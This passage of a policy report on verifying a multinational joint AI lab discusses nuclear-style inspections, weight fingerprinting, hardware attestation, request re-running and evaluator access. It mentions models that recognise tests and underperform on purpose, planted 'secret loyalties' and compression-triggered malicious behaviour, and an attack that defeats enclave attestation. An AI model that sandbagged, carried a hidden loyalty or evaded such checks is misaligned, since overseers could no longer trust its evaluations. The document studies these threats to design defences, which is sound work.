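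A joint lab could divide its secrets in a similar way. Inspectors would always be allowed to trace network cables, count machines and compare the running software with an approved list. The lab would hide its training methods, as centrifuge operators hide their rotors. Durst and colleagues advise designers to plan for inspection early because rebuilding a plant for it later is expensive, and the same would apply to an AI data centre.

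Surprise visits work much better against centrifuge operators than they would against an AI lab. If 14 visits a year fall at random, there is a 69% chance that at least one will fall within any given month. With four visits, the chance is 28%. But a host could secretly retrain a model in two days, and 14 random visits a year would give inspectors only about a 7% chance of arriving during that time. Rearranged pipes and traces of uranium can also reveal a centrifuge operator's violation later, whereas retraining may leave nothing in the hall for inspectors to find. The lab would need tamper-resistant logs to provide the kind of lasting evidence that wipe samples provide at a centrifuge plant.

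Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands ran a joint enrichment business but struggled to agree among themselves. By late 1981, Walker found, the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors over Almelo. Members of a joint lab should settle the access rules before they choose a site, because the host will have more bargaining power once the machines are on its territory. The centrifuge project's rules were meant to apply equally to all technology holders, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*. A joint lab's rules should likewise bind the host's own inspectors.

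Secrecy can still get in the way of inspection. In 2004, IAEA inspectors found large parts of Brazil's Resende enrichment plant hidden behind walls and coverings. Brazil said it was protecting proprietary information, and reached an agreement with the agency later that year. Under the IAEA's newer rules, a country has to explain in advance what it wants to hide and why. If it hides so much that inspectors can't do their job, the case can go to the agency's governing board. A joint lab's treaty should also require the lab to justify each thing it hides and to offer inspectors another way to answer their question.

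### A yes or no in place of the measurement

Inspecting nuclear warheads requires even more secrecy than inspecting centrifuges. An inspector could confirm that a sealed container holds part of a weapon by measuring the radiation from its plutonium, but a full measurement could also reveal how the weapon works. An information barrier solves this by putting the detector and a small computer inside a shielded box. The computer compares the measurement with agreed limits, turns on a green or a red light and discards the data.

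American weapons laboratories demonstrated a device to Russian officials at Los Alamos in August 2000 that checked six properties of a weapon component, including whether it contained more than a set amount of plutonium. Britain and Norway later developed a simpler device together. In their 2009 exercise, Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed state, and a cobalt source stood in for the weapon. No such device is yet in routine use under an arms control treaty.

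With this method, the owner of the weapon reveals only whether the object passes or fails. The inspectors don't see the measurement itself, so they can't notice anything odd that the designers hadn't thought to check. Someone could also build a fake that passes every test. The two sides have to fix the pass-fail limits in advance, because inspectors who could change them at will would soon learn the secret. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to narrow an amount of plutonium to about a thousandth of the possible range.

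Each side also has to trust the box. The owner fears that it will leak the measurement, and the inspectors fear that the owner has rigged it to show green. One solution is to build ten identical boxes, let the inspectors choose one at random for the real measurement, and let them take four of the others home to dismantle. If dismantling a rigged box always exposes it, rigging two of the ten gives the owner its best chance of cheating without getting caught, about 11%. The inspectors can't dismantle the box that took the real measurement, because it might still contain secret data.

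For a joint lab, the equivalent would be an enclave that reports only whether a model scored above an agreed limit. This suits a treaty rule such as "no deployment above this score", but it is a poor way to investigate a model that may recognise a test and deliberately underperform. A second program inside the enclave could read the model's written reasoning and report how many of the 400 answers mentioned a possible test. The member would then learn how far to trust the score, while the reasoning stayed inside the enclave.

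### Research that needs a less secure model

Sealed tests work when the member knows what it wants to ask, but white-box researchers often don't know this in advance. They notice a strange signal inside the model, change their code to look at it more closely, and follow whatever they find. If each change took the 27 minutes of discussion and approval that the 2024 pilot needed, 50 small experiments would take more than 22 hours.

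Researchers also cannot export the model's internal signals, called activations, and study them at home. Suppose the joint model has 100 layers and represents each word piece as 16,000 numbers per layer, at two bytes per number. The activations for a single word piece would take up 3.2 megabytes and need about 43 minutes to send out at ten kilobits per second. Researchers therefore have to work where the model is, with tools the lab has already approved.

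AI agents are also hard to test in an enclave. An agent may need to browse websites, install software and work for days, while the enclave has to block most outside connections. The lab could build imitation websites inside the enclave, but a model that recognises them as fake may behave differently.

For open-ended research, the lab could offer an older model whose capabilities open models already match, the kind it might let members take home. Researchers could work with it in a less heavily guarded building, bring in new tools the same day and take results home after a light review. Once they had a method that worked, they would submit the code for a sealed run on the newest model.

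Some methods need more than a quick final run. The Anthropic tool that describes a model's activations in words has to be trained using copies of the model under study. A member that developed such a tool on an old model would have to retrain it on the new one, using the lab's chips. The clause should therefore reserve computing time for inspectors.

Members also can't learn everything about a new model by studying older ones. If the host planted a secret loyalty in the newest model last month, they won't find it in last year's model. Members should keep the right to a fixed number of supervised hours with the newest model in the inspection room, so that their best researchers can follow up clues that a sealed test would miss.

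## How members can tell that the model they examined is the one in use

A member that has tested how much the newest model helps with chemical weapons has three scores and a record of the version that produced them. The scores are no use if the lab then runs a different version. Customers of commercial AI services already face this problem. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 of them were statistically incompatible with the weights those services were supposed to be running. Some may have used cheaper, compressed copies, but their customers still did not get the model they had asked for.

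### A fingerprint of the weights

When training ends, the lab runs the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number called a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte fingerprint. Changing just one of the trillion weights produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows how to make a second file with the same fingerprint. Fingerprinting the joint model takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second. Nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint, so every member can keep the fingerprint in its own country.

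A matching fingerprint proves that two files are identical, but not that the model is safe or that the lab trained it as agreed. The check also works only if the lab fingerprinted the right file, so members should have people present when training ends, and inspectors should confirm the fingerprint before each test.

If the lab has swapped the file, the fingerprints won't match, but a mismatch alone doesn't show whether the cause was a faulty disk or a secret retraining run. The lab can make mismatches easier to interpret by also fingerprinting the file in a million blocks of one megabyte each. A disk error would usually change one or two blocks, while ordinary retraining would change most of them.

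### Evidence that a machine has loaded the weights

Attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware, can link a fingerprint in an archive to what the chips are running. A member sends the machine a random number. The processor measures the software it started with, then signs the measurement and the random number with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The random number shows that the reply isn't a recording of an earlier one. The approved software includes a loader that fingerprints the weights and starts the model only if the fingerprint is correct.

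*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a working system of this kind. Its loader checks the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which breaks text into word pieces. In the system described in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the hardware also signs each answer together with the model's fingerprint, the input and the standing instructions.

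Members can rely on attestation only if they have read the approved software, the manufacturer's keys are still secret and nobody has tampered with the machine. A failed check shows up as an invalid signature, an unknown software version or no reply. The check would also fail if the lab updated the software in good faith but without notice, so the lab would have to get updates approved in advance.

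The hardware has improved since the double-blind pilots, which each used a single H100 chip. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell systems also encrypt the links between chips, so one enclave can hold a larger model. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises the same protection for a whole rack of its newer Vera Rubin chips at close to normal speed. But *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that the user of an eight-chip Blackwell system cannot yet get signed evidence of the software and routing settings that control the links between chips, and the operator manages both.

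A host with physical access to the servers is a bigger problem. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes using a cheap device to extract keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves, then using those keys to pass Nvidia's attestation on a machine running without any protection. The paper notes that some users now check whether a machine is in a secure building. Members of a joint lab already know where the machines are, but the host controls the building, so members would need their own seals and cameras on the servers and a list of approved processors drawn up at installation. As of 2026, attestation is good evidence that a careless administrator or outside hacker hasn't changed the model, but weak evidence that a host willing to open the servers hasn't.

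### Re-running a sample of requests

Inspectors can also check the model's answers without relying on the host's hardware keys. A language model usually picks each word piece partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the lab logs the seed with every request and answer, an inspector can run the same request and seed through a trusted copy of the examined model and check whether it would have made the same choices. The copy can process a whole logged answer at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it again.

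The match is rarely perfect, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Even so, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 98% of word pieces matched when both sides used the same seed. Its method reliably detected a model compressed to four bits per weight within 300 word pieces, while subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000. With the largest of the three models tested, at 30 billion parameters, the method sometimes missed the smallest changes if the checker's chips differed from the provider's. The lab should therefore give inspectors the same type of chip it uses. The tests covered compression, wrong settings and simulated bugs, but not a model retrained to favour one member, which might answer ordinary requests almost exactly as before.

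A mathematical proof of each answer would be more convincing than a sample, but producing one is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds to prove each word piece from a model with seven billion parameters. At that speed, proving an answer of 500 word pieces would take about 15 days.

A larger sample is more likely to include a request that was sent to a different model. Suppose the joint lab answers ten million requests a day and the host secretly sends 100 of them to a different model. Inspectors who re-run 300 random requests a day have about a 0.3% chance each day of picking one of those 100. If they re-run 10,000 a day, the chance is about 10% a day and 95% over a month. They would still have to recognise that the answer came from a different model.

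The host could also leave those 100 requests out of the log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the data centre's outside connection that fingerprints and timestamps everything going in or out. Members keep only the fingerprints. When they later ask about a particular moment, the lab has to produce data that match the fingerprints. An omitted request would show up as traffic missing from the log.

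A mismatch may still have an innocent cause. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that degraded its models' answers for weeks before anyone found it. The treaty should give the lab a deadline for explaining a mismatch and let inspectors repeat the test once they have the lab's explanation.

### Chips that could be running something else

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an earlier version of the proposal to fingerprint traffic, states that the method does not cover undeclared chips. A host could pass every check on the declared machines while running another model on undeclared hardware, so members also need to count the chips.

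The joint lab's 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 eight-chip servers. Two more servers, enough to run the model for a small group, would fit in one cabinet and draw about 16 kilowatts at Belfield's rate. That is 0.016% of the site's power, so they wouldn't show up on the electricity meter. Inspectors would have to go through every room with a floor plan, compare serial numbers with the list and trace any cable that leads somewhere unexpected.

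Declared chips can also do undeclared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) looks for training hidden inside ordinary use of a model by measuring the electric current the chips draw. Inspectors could order a server to fill its spare memory with random numbers and send them back, which would leave little room for a second set of weights.

A complete count proves only that the site has no spare machines. If the host has already taken the weights elsewhere, none of these checks will find the copy. The checks can show members which model answers their own requests, but they can't rule out that the host's intelligence service is using another one.

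### What can change after an inspection

Labs retrain models for good reasons, such as fixing a safeguard that testers have bypassed. Retraining produces new weights and a new fingerprint, so members will know that the model has changed. But a lab can leave the original weights unchanged and load a small add-on, called an adapter, that alters the model's behaviour. The fingerprint has to cover adapters too, as it does in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*.

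Members could use the method in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) to check that a retraining run was the one the lab declared. The lab records fingerprints at regular points during the run, and members choose some of the stretches between fingerprints to repeat. If the lab had tampered with only one stretch out of 1,000, members who repeated ten would have a 1% chance of finding it. When a run is short, repeating all of it is safer. A small run can create a secret loyalty, so every change to the weights should require at least repeating the agreed tests. Urgent fixes could go live immediately, with the tests repeated within two weeks.

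A host could make the model give one member vaguer advice without changing its weights. Companies routinely put instructions before a user's request to tell the model how to behave, and the host could add a hidden line to them. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure already runs a service whose public attestation policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software and these instructions. Re-running requests on a trusted copy also helps, because a copy that doesn't receive the hidden line will tend to give a different answer.

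Compressed versions are harder to judge. Compressing the weights makes a model cheaper to run but also changes some of its answers. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites research showing that a developer can build a model whose malicious behaviour appears only after compression, so an inspector who examined the full version would not see it.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) has an enclave compress the model and sign a statement linking the fingerprints of the full and compressed versions. The paper then tests the compressed version and treats the result as valid for the full one, which is risky if compression can change behaviour. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) favours repeating the compression and comparing the files, but this works only if the lab records the exact software and hardware it used. In a pilot, honest attempts to repeat the compression produced three different files, none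 of which matched the published one. Members would do better to test the compressed version that their ministries use.

| Change | Fingerprint and attestation | Re-running requests |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Detect it | Detects it if the sampled answers differ enough |
| Adapter | Detect it if the fingerprint covers adapters | Detects it if the sampled answers differ enough |
| Hidden instructions | Detect them if the attestation covers instructions | Detects them if they affect the sampled answers |
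| Compression | Detect it | Usually detects it within a few thousand word pieces |
| Use of a trigger already in the examined model | Miss it | Misses it |

### Huawei's code in British networks

Britain spent years trying to confirm that inspected software was the same as the software in use. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010 under an agreement between the government and Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. An oversight board, set up in 2014 and chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published annual reports on HCSEC's work.

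The inspectors could read Huawei's source code, the text that programmers write, but network equipment runs binaries, which software builds from that text. To confirm that they had read the right code, the inspectors had to build the product themselves and get a binary equivalent to Huawei's.

They first tried in 2011 and failed. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) explained that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised the full code and the means to build it. It delivered the code again by the end of 2017, and every new package contained more code than the old one.

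In July 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* gave only "limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks to national security. After much work on four trial products, Huawei could build one of them repeatably. The board expected the rest of the programme to finish by mid-2020.

The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) was more pessimistic the following March. No operator had been able to install the one repeatable version, because it depended on other software versions that British networks didn't have. Inspectors still couldn't be confident that the code they had examined was the code in use. They found build machines full of material left over from earlier work, tools that gave different results from the same input, and components with identical version numbers but different contents. HCSEC had described many of these faults in 2016, and Huawei had rejected its findings.

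Inspectors confirmed a match for eight product builds in 2019, but each build needed its own project, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei could keep producing matches. Four British operators were using five versions of one 5G base station, so inspectors learned little about the others by examining one. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, Huawei achieved a match for eight builds in 2020 and promised to do so for all carrier products sold in Britain from that December. The board still saw no overall improvement in software quality. The government had already announced in July 2020, after new American sanctions, that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. The NCSC had worried that the sanctions would make some products too hard to vouch for.

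The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. But when an inspector's build doesn't match, the inspector can't easily tell whether the supplier is disorganised or dishonest. The centre still did useful work, reporting several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018 alone. The board also warned that matching code to binary doesn't show whether the code is well written. Similarly, matching a model's fingerprint doesn't show whether the model is sound.

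A joint lab has an easier job in one respect, because inspectors can examine the same weights file that the chips load. The software around the model still has to be built from source code, as Huawei's did. The treaty should require repeatable builds before the first model goes into use, and a single version for all nine members.

### Whose equipment to trust

Every check runs on some machine. As with an information barrier for warheads, the inspectors fear that the machine is rigged, while the host fears that it could be used for spying. Even after both sides have approved a device, whoever handles it last could alter it.

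Random selection among identical devices, the remedy proposed for warhead inspections, would also suit the simple computers used for fingerprinting. If members supply these computers, the lab picks some at random, dismantles them and looks for hidden radios or storage. This works less well for an AI chip such as the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, because dismantling it would not reliably reveal a small malicious change.

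In joint construction, engineers from both sides agree on a simple design for a device, watch each other assemble it and lock it under two seals, so neither side can open it unnoticed. The host and at least two members that don't depend on it could build the fingerprinting machine this way. They would struggle to build an AI chip, so they would still have to trust a manufacturer for the machines that re-run requests.

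*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* suggests a way round this. Each side uses its own computers, and both need to trust only simple parts that they can inspect, such as a glass splitter that sends the same light signal down two fibres. The host's computer and the members' computer each read the weights file in a sealed room and calculate its 32-byte fingerprint. The host lets the members' result out only if it matches its own. The members then know that the host's machine gave the correct fingerprint, and the host knows that nothing else has left the room. The members' computer has held the weights, so it can never leave the room. If the results differ, a third machine, supplied by a member that both sides accept, can repeat the calculation.

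The same arrangement could re-run logged requests and output only a pass or fail. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes separating the powerful computers that do this work from the small, simple ones that control what information may leave, because engineers can check a small device much more thoroughly.

These systems are at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' method on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks such systems and publishes the results, including failures. After a workshop with about 40 participants, Cankaya described the field in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* as tiny and short of people and money.

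Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They are more optimistic about states that pool resources, because shared institutions normally give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the shared resources. A joint lab pools resources, but its members also need to verify what its data centre computes. They could start with access to the building, complete logs and attestation. They could also reserve space and cabling for the other equipment before the host installs the first chip.

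## Who inspects, who sees the results and who can cut off access

Good test equipment is of little use to a member state if only the host's officials may operate it. The inspection clause must also specify who inspects and who sees the findings, and limit the host's power to cut off the inspectors' access.

### Own staff, a common inspectorate or hired evaluators

Each of the nine members of the illustrative lab could send its own inspectors. The members could instead set up a common inspectorate, whose staff answer to the lab's governing council rather than to one government, or hire outside evaluators such as METR.

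A government trusts its own people most, and it can give them classified questions it wouldn't show to anyone else. But nine teams of six would bring 54 more people close to the weights, and much of their work would overlap. A small member might also struggle to find six specialists skilled enough to challenge the lab's engineers.

A government whose inspector finds a way past the model's safeguards might also keep it secret and use it against the other eight member states. Intelligence agencies don't always report the flaws they find in common software. The clause should require national inspectors to report such failures to the lab within a few days, although it would be hard to prove that a team had withheld one.

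A common inspectorate needs fewer people than separate national ones and has less reason to hoard its findings. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated. They also note that such a body would be hard to staff. Inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons body also loses experienced people because it limits its inspectors to seven years of service.

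A joint lab could afford to pay inspectors more. Twenty inspectors at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, less than 2% of the projected cost of a leading training run. Nine finance ministries might still dislike paying an inspector several times a minister's salary. The inspectorate would also need the power to change its tests without amending the treaty. The chemical weapons rules of 1997 still largely work, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months.

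Outside evaluators already have the skills and don't work for a rival state. Their weakness is that they depend on whoever signs the contract.

### What earlier treaties chose

Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026 about 60 people spent two days analysing it for lessons about AI, and two of the resulting articles tally who inspects. Both use the same 99 verification mechanisms (treaty provisions for checking that a state is keeping its promises) from 1959 to 2015.

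In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%). In multilateral treaties, institutions did the inspecting in 47% of cases. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, divide that 47% into 26% for bodies the treaty created and 21% for bodies that already existed.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues see a strong precedent for institutional inspectors, and they propose a new international body for a future AI treaty. The data show a weaker precedent than that. Even in multilateral treaties, the parties did the inspecting themselves in slightly more than half of the mechanisms. The 47% share for institutional inspectors is based on only 38 multilateral mechanisms, which gives it a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Several mechanisms can come from one treaty, so the real uncertainty is larger. The two articles also give different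 numbers of treaties for the 99 mechanisms (31 and 33), which may be because the work was done in a two-day sprint. Finally, the database records what states agreed to, which may differ from what would have worked best.

A joint lab also lacks one of the usual reasons for a common inspection body, which is to replace many separate arrangements between countries. Nine countries that all inspected each other at home would need 72 arrangements, but in a joint lab all nine teams go to the same building.

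Chennery and colleagues found that institutional inspectors tend to get access to broad areas, while states' own inspectors look closely at particular items. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutions use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. A joint lab could divide the work in the same way. A common inspectorate would run the continuous monitoring equipment and walk through the whole building, and a member's own specialists would visit for a few days to study one question in depth. Members could then keep their classified questions private without nine permanent teams on site, though states have accepted permanent teams before, for example at American and Soviet missile plants.

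The database also has ten clauses, all bilateral, in which states promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of watching from a distance. The nine members of a joint lab could adopt such a clause together, making it illegal for the host to disguise the heat or power use of an undeclared building.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies began placing outside evaluators in their offices in the autumn of 2026, and their agreements with these evaluators are the best guide to what hired inspectors can do. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September.

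Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Its six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require the team to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto publication.

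METR published its first results from this kind of access on 5 November. Its staff did the equivalent of eleven weeks' full-time work by about two and a half people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

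For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk assessment and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold, which it thought those models might already have crossed. Outsiders without this access could not have judged that point.

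Readers can't check most of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it notes. The two reviews covered different subjects, but evaluators who get deeper access will presumably see more that they can't publish.

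OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. METR is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

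| Evaluator and company | Team and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, and selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

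NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they can see anything more. Transluce is allowed to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so OpenAI at least risks embarrassment when it refuses.

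Under Transluce's terms, the full, unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public gets a redacted one. A joint lab's treaty could copy this term, with a representative of each member on the committee. The treaty should not copy the ban on publishing results about internal-only models if the ban would also keep those results from members, since a secret variant for the host's intelligence service would be an internal-only model. Apollo's evaluators also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. A host could suppress an employee's warning by withholding attestation, so that rule should not apply to reports that go only to members.

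Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it is understaffed and has close social ties to Anthropic, which can revoke whatever authority METR has. A treaty could fix the problem of revocable authority by having the members' council hire the evaluators, on contracts that neither the lab's managers nor the host can cancel. It could do less about social ties, because few people can do this work and many of them know each other.

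Money can compromise evaluators as well. METR and Transluce are not taking payment for these assessments. Goodfire's independence is less clear, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also says no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Members that hire evaluators should bar them from working for the lab or a competing lab for some time afterwards.

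Inspectors can also create risks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they got nothing sensitive, but considered both incidents near-misses. An evaluator that held nine governments' findings would attract more capable attackers, so it should leave those findings on the lab's machines. Government inspectors can do damage too, as in the July cyber test described in the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. The clause should specify who compensates the victims when an inspector's test escapes.

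### Who sees the findings

Two nuclear agreements take opposite approaches to sharing what inspectors learn. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, gives every member state access to both raw and processed monitoring data. The treaty is not yet in force, but most of its 337 planned facilities already send data to the states that signed. The treaty's staff process the signals, but member states decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test, and a country with good seismologists can check the staff's work.

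The IAEA keeps confidential most of what its inspectors learn. Its standard safeguards agreement forbids it to pass information about one country's plants to other countries. The agreement makes an exception for the agency's 35-member board and for staff who need to know. Other governments mostly receive conclusions, such as whether all declared nuclear material is still in peaceful use.

The difference makes sense because a record of the ground shaking won't help anyone build a bomb, but the layout of an enrichment plant might. A joint lab would produce both kinds of information. A score of 62% on the chemists' 400 questions is fairly harmless, although a thief could use it to judge what the model is worth. A transcript containing the model's instructions for making the weapon is more dangerous than a plant's layout, because a reader can follow it directly.

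The test-ban rule therefore suits scores, and the IAEA's rule suits the dangerous details behind them. But under the IAEA's rule, members have to take the inspectors' conclusions on trust. A lab with nine members can reduce that problem by letting a few cleared specialists from each member read most of the details in the inspection room.

| Finding | Who should receive it |
|---|---|
| Scores, summaries of logs and fingerprint checks | All nine members at the same time |
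| Full answers and written reasoning | Each member's cleared specialists, at the lab |
| Working bypasses and weapons instructions | The inspectorate and the staff who fix the problem; members learn how serious it is |
| One member's classified questions | That member alone, but all nine learn if a score passes an agreed danger limit |

All members should get the scores at the same time, because a government that learned first what the model could do to computer networks could repair its own systems, or attack someone else's, before the others knew.

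There is a case for sharing inspection evidence beyond the nine member governments. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and developers may have trained their models to do well on the usual tests. The governments will catch some mistakes by reading each other's evidence, but they could all be using the same faulty method. The inspectorate should publish its methods by default, and a model's scores once openly available models can do the same things.

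### Equal rights or rights by payment

Financial contribution is a reasonable basis for dividing votes or computing time among members, but a poor one for dividing inspections, which mainly protect the members that can be outvoted. A member that pays half the lab's costs may still expect half the inspections.

If the nine founders in Forethought's plan divided 1,000 hours of inspection a year in proportion to their equity, the United States would get about 776 hours, even though, as host, it already has its own people on the site. The other eight would get an average of 28 hours each, less than one working week. An equal split would give each member 111 hours.

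Under the test-ban treaty, rich countries pay far more than poor ones, but all are entitled to the same access to the data. A member that falls two years behind on its dues loses its vote. A joint lab could likewise give every member the same allowance of inspection hours and test computing. A member that wanted more tests could pay for them, provided that the others also got the scores.

Member states can have equal rights even if their access depends on their security. The lab could refuse to send sensitive scores to a ministry that stores them carelessly, as long as the host's ministries had to meet the same standard.

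### How American allies lost access in 2026

The American order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, came just before a summit of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reported, citing three diplomats who spoke to Reuters, that leaders there discussed giving selected "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Much of the discussion was with Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary who had sent the order, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies.

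Washington lifted the order at the end of June, but Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, wrote in early July that the United States still decided which allies could use the most capable models. Britain had been one of the few countries able to run evaluations from the start, while EU institutions were openly demanding access.

In September, Anthropic did not give UK AISI its new Mythos 5.1 model, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report from 24 September that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute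 until American authorities had tested them.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". But UK AISI had typically tested new models before their release, so the effect on Britain was new even if the policy already existed.

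The security argument has some force. Stanciuc reported that during a government test, an earlier Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours. But testing first also gave the United States a head start over Britain in finding such flaws.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. Neither the companies nor the White House had commented when the Straits Times published a Reuters account, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), also relying on newspaper reports, wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Britain was preparing to press for international regulation. Access seems to have resumed, because UK AISI has since described tests on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2.

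Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and Bloomberg described UK AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. The institute still lost early access for about a month, during which the two companies released at least four models. Its access was voluntary, so the White House could cut it off with a request to the companies, without a law or formal order.

A treaty would help most against requests of that kind. It could forbid the lab to take instructions from any single member about who may inspect, as international organisations commonly do for their staff. It could also require the lab to open each new model to all nine members on the same day. If the members needed time to repair their computer systems before a model's release, they could agree on the same period for all of them, including the host, of say three weeks.

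The host would still control the border, so it could refuse an inspector's visa or reject the most experienced inspectors one by one. Countries have the right to reject individual IAEA inspectors, and in 2023 Iran used that right to bar several of the agency's most experienced ones. Under the agency's newer rules, a country has one month to issue an inspector a multiple-entry visa valid for at least a year. A joint lab's host agreement should copy that rule and limit how many inspectors the host can reject. It should also exempt inspectors and staff from national orders like the one in June.

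A determined host could break all these promises, leaving the members with only a legal complaint. If the lab's machines needed the members' weekly approval to keep running, any four members could withhold it until the host let the inspectors back in.

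## What staff from rival states can notice and report

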